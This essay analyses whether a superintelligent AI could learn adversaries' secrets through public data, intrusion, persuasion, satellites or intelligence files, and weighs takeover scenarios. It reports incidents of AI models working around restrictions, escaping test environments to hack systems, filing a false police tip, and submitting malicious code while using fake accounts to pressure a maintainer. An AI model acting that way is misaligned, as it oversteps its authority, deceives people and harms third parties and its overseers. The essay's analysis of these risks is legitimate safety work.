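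Recent results suggest that existing data hold more information than people had extracted. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to work out which anonymous accounts belonged to the same person. At best, they matched 68 per cent of the users, with nine in ten matches correct. Older methods matched almost none at that accuracy. Even posts under a false name can contain many correlated clues, like the serial numbers on German tanks.

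Forecasting is a harder test, because it deals with events that have not happened yet. AI forecasters have come close to the best human ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the next year or two should show whether they stop there or go far beyond. They might stop because people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. As evidence, Daniel Reeves cites a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film revenues by only 3 to 6 per cent.

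In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting or persuasion. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that events have already disproved these predictions or soon will.

If AI forecasters become much more accurate than human analysts, it will show that public information contains more about the future than people realised. Their forecasts would be very useful to a government deciding whether to call up its reserves. An AI forecast that put the chance of invasion at 85 per cent, when human analysts put it at 50, might change the decision without any spy. It would still not give the hour of the attack or the road the tanks would take.

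Existing data are therefore enough to uncover some secrets but not others. They are more likely to suffice when many people leave traces of the secret, or when the answer is spread over files that nobody has read together, as with parts of the search for bin Laden. They are least likely to reveal a recent choice known to a few careful people.

### Secrets on networks

The Soviet engineer Adolf Tolkachev had to carry radar manuals home under his coat. Today such manuals may be files on a connected computer, which someone in another country can copy without recruiting anybody. An AI would still need access, but access through networks is now more useful, which favours a machine that can search them day and night.

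Yudkowsky's own story supports the premise, perhaps better than he intended. Humanity discovers that it is living in a simulation run by slow, stupid aliens, who send it pictures. People deduce much of the aliens' physics from the pictures alone. To escape, however, they persuade the aliens to give them Internet access, read their scientific papers, break into their servers and trick one of them into mixing some chemicals. Their deductions are brilliant, but the plan also depends on hacking and on aliens they can persuade or deceive.

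A government can also keep its most important secrets off networks. The planners of the Soviet deployment to Cuba passed sensitive messages on paper or by word of mouth, and bin Laden used a courier. These methods are slow, and an army that used them for everything could hardly function. An AI that was good at intrusion might therefore slow an opponent down even if it stole nothing.

### Asking thousands of people

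Human spies approach a few people, slowly and at great risk, while an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once. A reader in a discussion on Understanding AI asked what would stop an AI from persuading people to share what they know.

Lee answered that important knowledge is scattered in small pieces across an organisation, and that workers could not put some of it into words even if they wanted to. If a stranger started asking many employees oddly specific questions, their employer would probably notice and tell them not to answer. The reader was not convinced and pointed out that large organisations have a poor record against phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving away passwords or other information.

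Suppose one employee in 1,000 would give a stranger the secret, and one in 50 would report the approach. An AI that contacted 50 people would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding somebody willing and a 64 per cent chance of being reported at least once. If it contacted 1,000, the chance of success would rise to 63 per cent, but it should expect about 20 reports. An approach on this scale would be hard to keep secret from an organisation that collects such reports.

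Not every organisation has its staff report suspicious approaches, and the reports might go to twenty separate employers who never compare them. A failed approach also does much less harm to an AI than to a spy, who may go to prison. Approaching many people works best when thousands of them know some part of the answer, such as how busy a factory is, because an AI that needs the date of an attack has few people to try if only six know it.

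### Winning without the secret

The most serious objection is that an AI might not need anyone's secrets, because it could invent something that made them irrelevant. For example, the United States could drop the atomic bomb without a spy in the Japanese cabinet.

Bostrom has imagined a superintelligence that designs microscopic machines and releases them across the world. Lee objected that new machines take years of trial and error. Bostrom answered that a smarter designer would see many more possible designs and could pick one that worked despite the uncertainties. He compared this to Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone having to measure them.

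Critics of Heninger and Johnson make a similar point about chaos. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where it can be controlled, and one commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* wrote that only a fool gets into situations that require a genius. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong wrote that people cope with the weather largely by preparing for whatever comes. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that arguments from unpredictability would apply equally to people, who carry out plans anyway.

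In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee replies in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* that the book contradicts itself, because elsewhere it describes evolution as so complex that nobody could predict its specific results "no matter how clever you are". If living things are that hard to predict, even a superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

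Lee also points to the Second World War, when brilliant people designed the atomic bomb and broke German ciphers, but governments had to build enrichment plants and intercept the messages first. He expects any rogue AI to start with far fewer resources than its opponents, who could ask other AI systems for advice.

The argument from secrets does not cover an AI that wins with a new technology, because its first premise would no longer apply. Such an AI would need laboratories, materials and time instead. Three young physicists at Livermore designed a nuclear bomb from published science, but they would still have needed plutonium to build it. Facts about nature, unlike an adversary's secrets, can't be moved when someone looks for them, so the AI could be more confident of eventually finding what it needed. But people control most laboratories and would have many chances to notice what it was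 building.

Current evidence on invention is also mixed. Kapoor and colleagues write that AI is progressing rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers but increasingly lags on open-ended ones. They had frontier systems conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve.

### Computer intrusion

Hackers have already used AI for espionage. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

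People chose the targets, and Claude was unreliable at stealing secrets from them. It sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had stolen. A human officer who did this would be a fabricator, but Claude presumably did it by mistake.

By late 2026 AI agents had also reached outside systems without being told to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Usually Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. According to Reuters in December 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

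These incidents are evidence that an AI could gain access without waiting for a human to grant it. They are weaker evidence that it could obtain a war plan, because a general staff can keep its plans on isolated machines or on paper.

Intrusion does not need the owner's consent, but it usually leaves records on the target's computers. If the AI runs on a company's servers, the company may also see what it is doing, which is how Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign. Someone running a downloaded model would avoid the company's monitoring. Records help only if someone reads them in time. In July 2026 a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, and according to Fortune the police complained that detecting and reporting this had taken two months.

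### People as sources

Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive in conversation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) describes short online debates in which 900 people faced either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where there was a difference. But the participants risked nothing by changing their minds, whereas someone who hands over a military secret may be killed for it.

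Phishing is a closer comparison, because the victim does something harmful. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test messages to 101 people. About 54 per cent clicked the link in messages that an AI had researched and written by itself. The share was the same for messages by human experts and 12 per cent for ordinary junk mail. The people who clicked did not know they were helping an attacker, so they did not have to decide whether to betray anyone.

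*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concerns a test in July by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the test does not show how the model would behave for an ordinary user.

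When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is harder to interpret. In the scenario, the model was trying to get code accepted rather than learn a secret, but inventing several people who seem to agree is an old method of deception. Garbo used it for years with his imaginary sub-agents.

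Lee thinks an AI would be bad at recruiting people because it starts with no friends and cannot meet anyone face to face. The history of espionage partly supports him. Tolkachev, Penkovsky and Kuklinski all sought out the United States, partly because they wanted to harm the Soviet system and believed a powerful government could use what they brought. An AI acting alone could offer money, as the KGB did to Ames, but it could hardly smuggle a family out of Warsaw, as the CIA did for Kuklinski. It might do better by pretending to be a government, an employer or a friend.

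AI companies still worry about human spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its most advanced AI work. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and that it expected more to try. These companies can use some of the best AI available, and their precautions suggest that they expect rivals to keep using people to get into secured areas.

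### Satellites, submarines and mobile missiles

Countries with nuclear weapons hide some of them on submarines and on lorries that move around, so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a surprise attack. The locations of all these hidden weapons would be perhaps the most dangerous set of locations an AI could find.

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors, data processing and weapons were making hidden nuclear forces more vulnerable. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), by Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University, judged that submarines would likely become detectable by the 2050s. Edward Geist of RAND is more doubtful. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that AI also helps the hiding side, which can use it to design decoys and false signals.

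Better analysis could make a difference on land. Suppose photographs show 50 missile launchers hidden among a million lorries. Software that detects 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher would raise about 1,050 alarms, of which only 5 per cent would be real. A better program that made that mistake only once in 100,000 lorries would give a commander a much more useful list from the same photographs, with about 60 alarms, of which 83 per cent would be real.

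No program can recognise a launcher that was in a tunnel when the satellite passed. Detection is harder underwater, where light and most radio waves do not travel far, so navies rely mainly on sound. An AI might pick out a faint engine noise that a human listener would miss, but only if a microphone was close enough to record it.

An attacker would also have to find almost everything. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of locating each of ten submarines at a given moment, it would find all ten only 35 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, it would find them all 90 per cent of the time, leaving one chance in ten that at least one submarine survives to retaliate. But in a conventional war, finding half of an enemy's launchers could be extremely useful.

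An AI without sensors would have to buy satellite images, break into someone else's system or work for a government that has satellites. Commercial satellite companies keep records of what their customers order, so an unusual interest in one missile base might attract attention, though the people at the base would probably not notice.

### AI inside intelligence services

The easiest way for an AI to get access to these secrets is for an intelligence service to provide it. An AI working there could, without deceiving anyone, read what agents, satellites and intercepts had supplied.

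The CIA is moving in that direction. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive." In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, warns that American intelligence could become obsolete before it notices unless it changes how it works.

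An AI that could read all of a service's files might have connected the two versions of Hamas's attack plan, or flagged sooner the wall that contradicted Curveball's account, since the evidence in both cases was already in the files. It could also identify for collectors which missing fact would do most to settle a question. Secrecy rules would limit these benefits, because services keep the names of agents and the details of operations apart. An AI with permission to read everything would be more useful, but it would also do more damage if an enemy gained control of it or it acted against its owners.

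Each channel depends on different people and leaves different evidence:

| Channel | What it could reach | Whose help or consent an AI would need | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | Anything with clues in print or online | Nobody's | Little or none |
| Computer intrusion | Files on connected machines | Nobody's, unless it has to trick a user | Records at the target, and perhaps at the AI company |
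| Human sources | Plans, beliefs and papers kept offline | At least one person, who may not know whom he is helping | Messages, payments and memories |
| Commercial satellites | Objects in the open | The company selling the pictures | Customer records |
| Military sensors | Submarines, missiles and signals | The government that owns them | Internal records |
| Intelligence files | Whatever the service has collected | The service | Internal records |

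### Feeding an AI false information

titotal's article on the falling apple ends with a trick. It shows readers a picture of an apple and another of some grass and invites them to consider what a superintelligence could deduce about gravity. The pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made without either Newton's or Einstein's laws. An AI that reasoned perfectly from them would have been studying an artist's decisions.

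An adversary who knew which channels an AI relied on could deliberately mislead it by parking dummy launchers where satellites would see them, leaving a false plan on a server he expected it to search, or having an official answer its messages under supervision. Benthall notes that even a correct use of Bayes' rule can make predictions worse if the data are a biased sample. Even if an AI could read a million reports in an hour, they would deserve little more weight than a single report if one enemy office wrote them all, as with the reports from Castro's double agents.

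Wide reading would give an AI some protection against false reports, because liars make mistakes and the AI could check each claim against everything else it held. A lone fabricator like Curveball would have trouble passing these checks. They would work less well against a well-run deception, because the people running it make sure that the false reports agree. If German analysts in 1944 had compared their sources on Calais more diligently, they might only have become more confident that the Allies would land there.
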